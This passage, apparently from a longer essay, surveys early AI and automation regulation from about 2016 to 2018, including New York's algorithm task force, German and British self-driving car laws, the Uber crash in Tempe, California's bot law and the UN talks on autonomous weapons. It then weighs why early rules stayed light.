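Not having a list of the city's systems also hindered the task force. Members from outside the government repeatedly asked which systems the city used, but in April 2019 the chairs told the council that they did not plan to produce a list. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published its own list, compiled from news reports and public documents. It was incomplete, but it showed that people could identify some automated decision systems without an agreed definition. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the police, fire, education and transport departments.

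The task force's 20 members, all volunteers, collected more than 400 suggestions and reported in November 2019. They recommended a central office to advise agencies, but disagreed about whether it should have enforcement powers. To detect bias, they wanted agencies to look for differences in both outcomes and errors, but they did not say which measure should take priority when the two conflict, the central problem in the COMPAS dispute. The New York Civil Liberties Union told the council that New Yorkers had learned little about the systems the city used (NYCLU, 2020).

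The mayor appointed an algorithms officer, and the council returned to the idea it had dropped in 2017. A law that took effect in 2022 requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.

### Germany lets the driver look away

Carmakers had the opposite complaint from Vacca's. They wanted permission to sell cars with automated driving systems, which existing law didn't clearly allow because it assumed a human driver. Germany amended its road traffic act to allow these cars, with effect from 21 June 2017.

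The amendment covers cars with systems that can drive in some conditions but may prompt a person to take over. According to the law firm Ashurst, such a system must obey traffic rules, let the driver switch it off at any time and give enough warning before handing back control. The driver may look away from the road, but must take over when prompted or when circumstances obviously require it. A recorder stores whether the person or the system was driving.

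The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told the Bundestag that the manufacturer would obviously be liable when the automated system was driving. The German patent office's *Autonomous driving, part 2* quotes this remark but does not compare it with the act, which left the owner liable as before. Bird & Bird's *German government publishes draft bill for automated driving* reports that the government doubled the limit on the owner's liability for malfunctions of such a system, to as much as €10 million. The owner's insurer would pay the victim and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

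Dobrindt also said that human error caused 90% of accidents. Even if that is right, it does not show how many accidents automated cars would prevent, because they make mistakes of their own. The government also relied on drivers to take over after a period of not paying attention, but the act did not say how many seconds they would have to do so, which international rules later set at ten.

In a report the same month, an ethics commission advised that if an accident was unavoidable, a car must never choose between people by age, gender or physical condition. The principle was reasonable, but such dilemmas were rare, and ordinary perception errors were much more likely to hurt somebody.

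The law had little effect on the roads at first. Mercedes-Benz (2021) announced the first approval of such a system in December 2021, more than four years later, and it worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* reports that the company has since decided to drop it from its newest models, beginning with the 2026 S-Class. Germany passed a second act in 2021 for vehicles with no driver on board, but this act still requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle from outside, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

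### Britain makes the insurer pay first

British legislators concentrated on compensation. Under ordinary law, a cyclist hit by a car that was driving itself would have to prove either that a driver was careless, when nobody was driving, or that the car had a defect, which could mean a long dispute about software.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, an injured cyclist only has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer pays and can then claim the money back from anyone else who was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act also covers the person in the car, unlike ordinary motor insurance, which does not compensate drivers for injuries they cause to themselves. The insurer can refuse to pay an owner who altered the software against the terms of the policy or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

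This solved the problem that had led the European Parliament to consider making robots "electronic persons", and it required no new legal status. It also means the cyclist gets paid even if no engineer can explain why a neural network missed the bicycle. The companies can argue about the cause afterwards.

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* applies only to vehicles on an official list. To qualify, a car must be able to drive itself safely without anyone monitoring it, at least in some situations. Ministers wanted fully self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*. But the government brought the act's first section into force only in April 2021, and in September 2023 the law firm Browne Jacobson was still advising insurers to prepare for the first approvals. Until then, the act's rule on accidents had no vehicles to apply to. In 2024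 Parliament passed a much fuller law on how to authorise such vehicles and who is responsible for their driving.

### The SELF DRIVE Act and the crash in Tempe

The US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act on 6 September 2017 by a voice vote, after its commerce committee had approved it by 54 votes to 0. Supporters argued, as Dobrindt had, that human error caused most road deaths. The bill combined new duties with more freedom for manufacturers:

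- Companies would have to send the federal government safety assessments and write plans for cybersecurity and privacy.
- The government could exempt up to 100,000 cars a year per manufacturer from existing safety standards, in stages, instead of 2,500. A company could then sell cars without a steering wheel.
- States could no longer set their own rules for how automated cars were designed or performed, although they would still control licensing and insurance.

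A Senate committee approved a similar bill in October 2017, but objections from individual senators kept it from reaching the floor. On 14 March 2018, five Democratic senators wrote that the bill did not do enough for safety.

Four days later, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The safety operator at the wheel was looking down while her phone streamed a television programme.

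The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, while travelling at 44 miles an hour, so it had enough time to stop. The failure happened in stages:

1. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between them several times. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing.
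2. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It therefore could not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path.
3. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but engineers had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms.
4. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

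The first stage resembles the distributional shift that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, and the second was a programming choice. A regulator could have asked Uber how the car handled people outside crosswalks, but Arizona did not require companies to submit such evidence before testing.

Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, so one death put their rate of deaths per mile far above the rate for human drivers, though one crash is too little evidence for a reliable comparison. The operator had failed to be ready to intervene when needed, as the German law requires of drivers. Her duty was stricter than theirs, because she was supposed to watch the road the whole time.

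Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber to test in the state, but on 26 March he suspended its permission. Eight months earlier, he had questioned Elon Musk's call for regulation. Uber stopped testing everywhere for nine months and later sold its self-driving division. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

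The rules changed very little. California began accepting applications for tests without a driver two weeks after the crash, as it had planned. Federal safety assessments stayed voluntary, although the investigators wanted them to be compulsory, and the federal road safety agency did not order companies to report crashes involving automated systems until 2021. The Senate bill failed at the end of 2018. The crash probably made it harder to pass, but the senators' letter shows that its passage was already in doubt.

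### California's bots

In September 2018 California passed a law on bots, online accounts run by software. Legislators were responding to Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, and to fake accounts that made products and opinions look more popular than they were. Bots were hard to identify, and researchers in 2017 could only estimate that they made up between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts.

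Since July 2019, it has been illegal to use a bot to deceive a Californian online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. An earlier draft would have made large platforms investigate accounts that users reported, but the legislature removed that requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that people would use it to silence others.

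The final version avoids the technical problem of detecting bots, but someone must still detect one before a prosecutor can act, and the prosecutor must then prove that its owner intended to deceive. Foreign intelligence agencies were unlikely to comply. The law covers websites and apps with at least 10 million American visitors a month, so it probably did not apply to Duplex, a Google program that phoned businesses in a human-sounding voice in a demonstration that May.

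The state has made little visible use of the law. A narrower law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled. It does not require proof of intent to deceive.

### General AI in a resolution and a bill

California's legislature also addressed long-term risk in 2018, when it passed a concurrent resolution endorsing the 23 Asilomar principles without opposition. A concurrent resolution states an opinion and creates no legal duties, so a developer could have ignored the principle on strict controls for self-improving systems without breaking any law. In 2025, California passed its first law requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

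A group of Democrats and Republicans in Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in December 2017. It defined general AI as a "notional future" system with apparently intelligent behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. The word "apparently" avoided any argument about whether a machine really thinks, and including emotional and social behaviour set a high standard. The bill defined narrow AI separately, a distinction newspapers often missed, and gave games, translation and self-driving vehicles as examples.

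The bill would have created an advisory committee to study jobs, bias, privacy and American competitiveness. It did not propose to regulate either kind of AI, and it never got out of committee.

Parts of the bill survived in the annual defence law that Congress passed in August 2018. The law's definition of AI was very similar to the bill's but left out general AI. The law also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which studied how the United States could stay ahead of its rivals.

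### The letter on autonomous weapons

AI researchers asked for a ban in only one area, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on these weapons. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by its release, including Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who disagreed with one another about superintelligence. They thought such weapons were feasible within years and wanted a ban on offensive ones "beyond meaningful human control".

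The signatories' main argument was that autonomous drones need only cheap parts and software, while nuclear weapons need materials that are rare and hard to produce. They warned that if one major military power built autonomous weapons, others would follow, and the weapons would soon reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

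Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that a machine might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because it would not shoot out of fear or revenge. Nobody had built a machine that could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, so his argument supported further research more than deployment.

Enforcement was a harder problem for supporters of a ban. Inspectors can look for a chemical plant, but a software update may be the only difference between a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire and one that doesn't. Many navies already had guns that could shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which is why the letter called for a ban only on offensive weapons.

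### Talks without a treaty

In late 2016 the countries in the United Nations convention on conventional weapons agreed to replace their informal talks with an official group of experts. Its first meeting, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because some governments had not paid their dues. That August, the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Musk, published a second letter urging the group to work harder.

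The group finally met in Geneva in November 2017 and twice more in 2018. By April 2018, 26 countries wanted a ban. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed negotiating a treaty, and the group worked by consensus, so any one of them could block negotiations. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

Governments also chose definitions that suited their positions. Britain reserved the term "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent". Almost no system likely to be built soon would have met that definition, so Britain could promise never to use autonomous weapons while giving up very little. The House of Lords committee noticed this in 2018 and asked the government to bring its definition into line with those of other countries, but the government declined.

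In August 2018 the group agreed on a list of possible guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Neither point was new, and the list was not binding. Talks have continued since then, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted for further consultations, with 166 countries in favor and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

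### The measures compared

| Measure | Risk addressed | Binding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (adopted 2016, applied 2018) | Important decisions made by software alone | Yes | Courts extended it to credit scores in 2023, and established a right to an explanation under Article 15 in 2025 |
| New York City, Local Law 49 (2018) | Opaque or biased city software | Only the duty to set up a task force and publish its report | No agreed definition; four systems reviewed; annual reporting came in a later law |
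| Germany, road traffic amendment (2017) | Unclear rules for cars that drive themselves part of the time | Yes | First system approved in December 2021 |
| Britain, Automated and Electric Vehicles Act (2018) | Victims left without compensation | Yes, for listed vehicles | Began to take effect in 2021; no vehicle approved by September 2023 |
| US SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | Road deaths, and differing state rules | No; passed only the House | Died in 2018 |
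| California, bot disclosure law (2018) | Bots that deceive buyers and voters | Yes, if the user intends to deceive | Little visible enforcement |
| California, Asilomar resolution (2018) | Harm from AI in general, including long-term risk | No | No legal effect |
| US FUTURE of AI Act (2017) | Effects of AI on jobs, privacy, bias and competitiveness | No; never left committee | A similar definition of AI, without general AI, entered a 2018 defence law |
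| UN talks on autonomous weapons (2017–2018) | Machines that kill without human control | No | A list of possible principles and no treaty |

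## Did poor understanding keep early rules light, or did something else?

By the end of 2018, legislators had passed binding rules for some automated decisions, self-driving cars and deceptive bots, but none for developers of general AI. Many legislators did not understand the technology, which is the simplest explanation for the lack of rules. But legal scholars had reasons to expect few early rules even from legislators who did understand it.

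### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the American law professor Gary Marchant blamed gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. He expected some rules to go out of date and some problems to have no real oversight.

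The early laws on automated cars do not fit this account. Britain and Germany passed them years before any car qualified under them. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which applies to any technique, also kept up with the technology. Rules become outdated fastest when legislators tie them to one kind of machine, as the European Parliament did when it asked for a register of physical robots.

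The British scholar David Collingridge described a harder problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that people know too little about a new technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development", and that by the time the harms are apparent, control is "costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control becomes difficult because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those who benefit from it then obstruct attempts to control it. Passing laws faster would not resolve this dilemma, because legislators would still not know what to put in them.

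The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had much the same difficulty in mind in 2016, when it hoped its inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". The lawyer John Frank Weaver instead wanted legislators to regulate AI "early and often", and the ethicist Wendell Wallach wanted controls before a technology became entrenched. A 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog sceptical of regulation, criticised both.

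Genus and Stirling think people who cite Collingridge's dilemma neglect his remedy. He advised governments to keep their decisions easy to correct, keep several technical options open, and avoid depending on a few large units with expensive, specialised infrastructure. A city that followed this advice might lease bail software for two years and keep staff who could assess defendants without it, so that it could drop the software if it turned out to be unfair.

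### Scherer's agency

The most detailed early proposal for regulating AI came from an American lawyer. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, first gave four reasons why AI would be harder to regulate in advance than cars or nuclear power:

- Developers can work discreetly. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can contribute, so there may be no factory to inspect.
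- They can be far apart. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning software.
- They can build the parts separately, sometimes years apart, without knowing what anyone will use them for.
- Outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

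Scherer acknowledged that if computing power turned out to be crucial, only governments and large companies might be able to build advanced AI for many years, and regulators could easily find them. This happened with the largest models. By Scherer's figures, a typical laptop of 2012 could do 50 billion calculations a second. At that speed it would need more than six million years to do 10²⁵ calculations, the amount above which EU law now presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The other difficulties return after training, because some companies publish their models' parameters and anyone can then modify them.

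Scherer took it for granted that legislators would lack expertise. Only the members of a committee hear its witnesses, and lobbyists supply much of the rest of what legislators learn. But a legislature can set the goals and leave the details to specialists. Under Scherer's Artificial Intelligence Development Act:

1. Congress would create an agency staffed by AI specialists. They would write the legal definition of AI and revise it regularly, and Congress would approve each version.
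2. A developer who wanted a certificate would test the system in a closed environment and give the agency its source code and the results. The agency would run its own tests and judge, among other things, whether the system's goals matched people's and whether people could control it.
3. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win compensation.
4. Anyone harmed by an uncertified system would not have to prove negligence, and could claim the full loss from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated it.

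If an uncertified delivery robot injured someone, causing a $1 million loss, and its developer was bankrupt, the victim could recover the full amount from the shop that sold it. Shops would therefore have a strong reason to insist on certificates, and the agency would not need to ban anything. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, the law might have to require approval before sale, as it does for new drugs.

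Congress did not adopt the proposal, although Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* and others discussed it. The proposal still weakens the argument that poor understanding kept early rules light. Few legislators understand pharmacology or aircraft engines, yet they created agencies to regulate drugs and aircraft, and from 2016 they had a plan for doing the same with AI.

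### Six explanations and what they predict

Each of the main explanations for the light early rules would lead one to expect something different in the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Legislators did not understand AI | Better-informed bodies regulate more |
| Experts expected general AI too late | Well-informed bodies leave general AI alone, and act when forecasts change |
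| States were competing | The governments keenest to lead in AI regulate least |
| Companies resisted | Drafts get weaker after companies object |
| Existing law seemed sufficient | New laws appear mainly where old ones block a product or leave victims without a remedy |
| Governments preferred soft law | Officials publish codes even where they could pass laws |

### Did better-informed bodies regulate more?

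The House of Lords committee questioned 57 witnesses and then advised against a general law. White House officials knew the research on AI accidents well enough to copy its list of problems into their report, and they also did not propose a general law. The European Parliament asked for much more regulation, in a resolution drafted by a member who said she was not a scientist. In these cases the better-informed bodies wanted less regulation. But there are only three cases, and Parliament was free to be ambitious because it was only asking the Commission to act.

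Individual experts were cautious about law too. In his Senate testimony, Brockman wanted developers to consider safety from the start, but he did not ask for rules requiring it. He wrote that the best way to ensure a good future "is to invent it". His laboratory stood to gain from that advice, but Oxford researchers who worried about superintelligence also told Parliament it was too early to legislate for it.

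Experts asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, but several of the states with the most advanced armed forces opposed a treaty. A better explanation of machine learning probably would not have changed their positions.

Ignorance did affect the quality of what legislators wrote. Two members of Congress misdescribed COMPAS's errors, and the European Parliament demanded that people always be able to understand an AI system's computations. Parliament's mistake would have produced a stricter rule than it probably intended, so ignorance does not always lead to light regulation.

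The best evidence that poor understanding kept early rules light comes from Britain, where ministers could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. The Commons committee warned that policymakers tend to understand new technologies "too late in the day" to influence them much. But even after hearing the evidence, its members thought a general law was premature.

### The experts' dates

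Officials who asked experts how far away general AI was mostly reported the answers accurately. The White House's estimate of "decades" agreed with the surveys, and the Lords committee's "little to no progress" was a fair summary of what many researchers believed in 2018. Galanos recommended including more AI experts in policymaking, but on this question those experts would mostly have confirmed what officials had already heard. Much of the error was in the experts' forecasts, although the White House was more confident than the respondents to the survey it cited.

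If governments held back because researchers thought HLMI was far off, they should have done more once researchers expected it sooner. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, researchers forecast a much earlier arrival for HLMI. That year Britain founded its AI Safety Institute and EU legislators agreed on duties for developers of general-purpose models. This fits the prediction, but ChatGPT had also given legislators a product they could try for themselves, which may have influenced them more than any survey.

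The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had rules for present uses of AI but none specifically for general-purpose models. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive had hardly changed since 2016, so the expectation that it was far off did not stop the Commission from regulating AI that companies were already using. Those forecasts can explain why early laws ignored general AI, but not why so few dealt with bail software.

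### China's plan and America's commission

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It aims for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

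In the plan, the council also expected AI to threaten jobs and privacy and to create problems for international relations, and it promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It scheduled the first ethical norms and regulations for 2020, an initial system of AI laws and security assessments for 2025, and more complete laws for 2030. It wanted officials to supervise how algorithms were designed and used, and to work out who was responsible when AI caused harm. It also wanted to use AI to detect shifts in public psychology and maintain social stability, so its idea of safety included the security of the state.

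China put some of this into practice with binding rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022, and rules for generative AI, which followed in 2023. So a government can be determined to lead in AI and still regulate it, contrary to what the competition explanation predicts.

Competition had a clearer effect in the United States. The defence law that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), the law reflected concern about competition with China, as well as about ethics and partnerships with companies. The commission's main sponsor was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. In a statement published by the White House, Trump welcomed the commission but objected that members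 of Congress would appoint 12 of its 15 commissioners.

The papers of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) list the subjects Congress told the commission to study. The first five were American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, developments abroad, research investment and the recruitment of talent. The risks of military AI, including escalation and the laws of war, came next, followed by ethics. A later item was how to manage the technology as it evolved.

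The commissioners understood the risks, but Congress asked them mainly how to stay ahead in AI. They included Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore and Steve Chien, three of the four witnesses at the first Senate hearing on AI. Another member, Jason Matheny, had worked on threats to human survival at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Competition with China can explain only part of why early rules were light, because the White House and Commons reports came out nine months before the Chinese plan. American politicians already worried about foreign rivals in 2016, but that worry had much more influence on what Congress did in 2018.

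### Industry and existing law

Scherer expected large companies to have more influence over legislatures, agencies and courts because they have more money to spend on lobbying, expert advice and lawsuits. The commission's members included senior figures from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In New York, the council dropped its disclosure rules after a technology trade group objected, but the city's own technology officials had objected too, so the trade group may not have been decisive.

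Companies sometimes wanted new laws, and they did not always get them. German carmakers needed a law before they could sell cars that drove themselves, and Germany passed one. American carmakers would have benefited from the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate did not pass it. In July 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly asked governments to regulate facial recognition, but Congress did not pass a law on it. Lobbying explains the removal of some clauses better than it explains the lack of any law on general AI, because legislators had hardly proposed one for companies to resist.

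The idea that existing law was enough fits the pattern of statutes better. The German and British laws on self-driving cars each filled a gap in older rules. Regulators already oversaw drones, medical devices and banks, so officials could leave the use of AI in those areas to those regulators. In New York, no outside regulator checked the software that city departments bought, and the city council tried to fill that gap.

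In 2017 the European Commission told Parliament that existing laws already applied to robots. This is weak evidence of its motives, because officials who do not want to legislate can always say that existing law is sufficient. But the Commission then spent several years reviewing those laws and proposed new ones in 2021, which suggests that the statement was sincere.

### Codes instead of laws

Soft law grew much faster than binding law. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) lists 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies wrote 18. The count is broad, since it includes the White House report and the European Parliament committee's report on robotics.

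Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them. The same word could also mean different things. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A company that promises transparency may mean a better explanation tool, while a regulator may mean an inspection.

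Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, two weeks before the White House report came out. Members endorsed a short list of tenets, in which they opposed uses of AI that would violate human rights. Campaign groups joined later. One of them, Access Now, left in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

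The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published drafts of its guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, in 2016 and 2017. The drafts included a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, which no law of the period covered. The institute also began to turn some of its advice into technical standards. A customer's contract can require a supplier to meet a standard, and a court can enforce that contract.

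Critics accused companies of "ethics washing", or publishing principles to look responsible and persuade governments that laws are unnecessary. Jobin and colleagues reported the suspicion that companies were using soft law "to eschew regulation altogether".

Marchant answered the sceptics in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure compliance. He still thought it irresponsible to wait for legislation. Fifteen years earlier he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no law specific to it.

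Marchant also argued that codes work when somebody outside the courts enforces them. Leading journals refuse papers on stem cells unless the researchers show they followed agreed standards, so scientists have a strong reason to comply. Governments had created more of the 634 programmes than any other kind of organisation, which makes it hard to dismiss soft law as a company tactic. But Marchant conceded that companies have less reason to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, and those are often the guidelines the public most needs.

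The ethics-washing charge is partly about motives, which are difficult to prove. Its claim that codes prevent laws is easier to test. The European Commission's experts published their guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission proposed a binding law two years later, so a code need not prevent a law. But Britain chose a code and advisory bodies in 2018 and was still debating a general law eight years later.

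### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. Days later, it published its voluntary AI principles, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

Google called its AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. They set out seven objectives and four kinds of AI that the company would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The weapons pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Whether that included Maven was open to argument, because the immediate purpose of software that labels vehicles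 in a video is analysis, even if officers later use the labels to choose targets. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had not specified how Google would be accountable for following the principles.

Google dropped its commitments on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, nearly seven years after making them. According to Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, justified the new policy by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) accused the company of backtracking.

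Google's employees got the company out of a military project within months, faster than any legislature could have acted. But Google could withdraw its promise at any time, and competition gave it a reason to. A government that relied on such promises in 2018 was assuming that the companies' circumstances would stay the same.

### Which causes mattered most?

For general AI, researchers' mistaken forecasts seem to have mattered more than legislators' own ignorance. If legislators in 2017 had understood AI as well as the typical researcher, they would have expected HLMI in the middle of the century or later. They would probably have written better rules on bail software but still left general AI alone. If researchers had instead told them that, within six years, one program would write essays, computer code and legal letters for anyone who asked, the White House would have found it harder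 to argue that long-term concerns should have little impact on policy.

For harms that AI was already causing, existing law was probably the main reason early rules stayed light. Without regulators for roads, medicines and banks, governments would have needed new statutes much sooner. Company resistance mainly weakened texts that legislators had already begun to write. Governments chose soft law partly because of the other causes, since a code is an obvious choice for a government that expects little danger soon, trusts its existing regulators or doesn't want to slow its own companies. This ranking depends on a judgement about what would have happened without each cause, and records of private discussions between ministers and companies could change it.

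### Would a 2017 law on general AI have worked?

Defenders of waiting can argue that nobody in 2017 could have written a good law on general AI, and the drafts of the time support them. The FUTURE of AI Act's definition of general AI included emotional and social behaviour. If Congress had attached duties to that definition, the developers of language models could have argued for years that their products did not meet it. The European Parliament's register of robots would not have covered language models. A law modelled on the most impressive programs of 2017, which learned games by playing for reward, would also have suited language models badly, because GPT-1 learned by predicting words in 2018.

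Scherer's act would have aged better because specialists could have updated the definition. OpenAI would have had to get ChatGPT certified or accept strict liability for the harm it caused. But the agency would have asked developers for source code, which reveals little about a neural network without its parameters. Liability also requires a surviving plaintiff and a defendant who can pay, so it is a poor safeguard against losing control of a very capable machine.

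A law that only required reporting would have been easier to get right. Suppose that in 2018 Congress had required developers to report any training run that used more computation than AlphaGo Zero, the largest then known. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about twice as much in 2020, by the company's figures. Officials would have learned about large language models two years before ChatGPT, even if nobody in Congress had guessed that language would be the important application. The rule would have missed dangerous systems that needed little computation and covered some harmless ones that needed a lot, but the main burden would have been paperwork, and the agency in charge could have changed the threshold.

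Such a reporting rule would also have followed Collingridge's advice, because it would have produced knowledge early and been easy to correct. Brockman had recommended something similar to the Senate, but with voluntary meetings instead of a legal duty. The case for waiting is therefore strong for detailed rules on how to build general AI, but much weaker for reporting requirements.

Waiting also had a drawback, since companies and their customers came to depend on AI before most of the rules existed. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk uses days before they were due to apply. Collingridge would have expected this, although the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.
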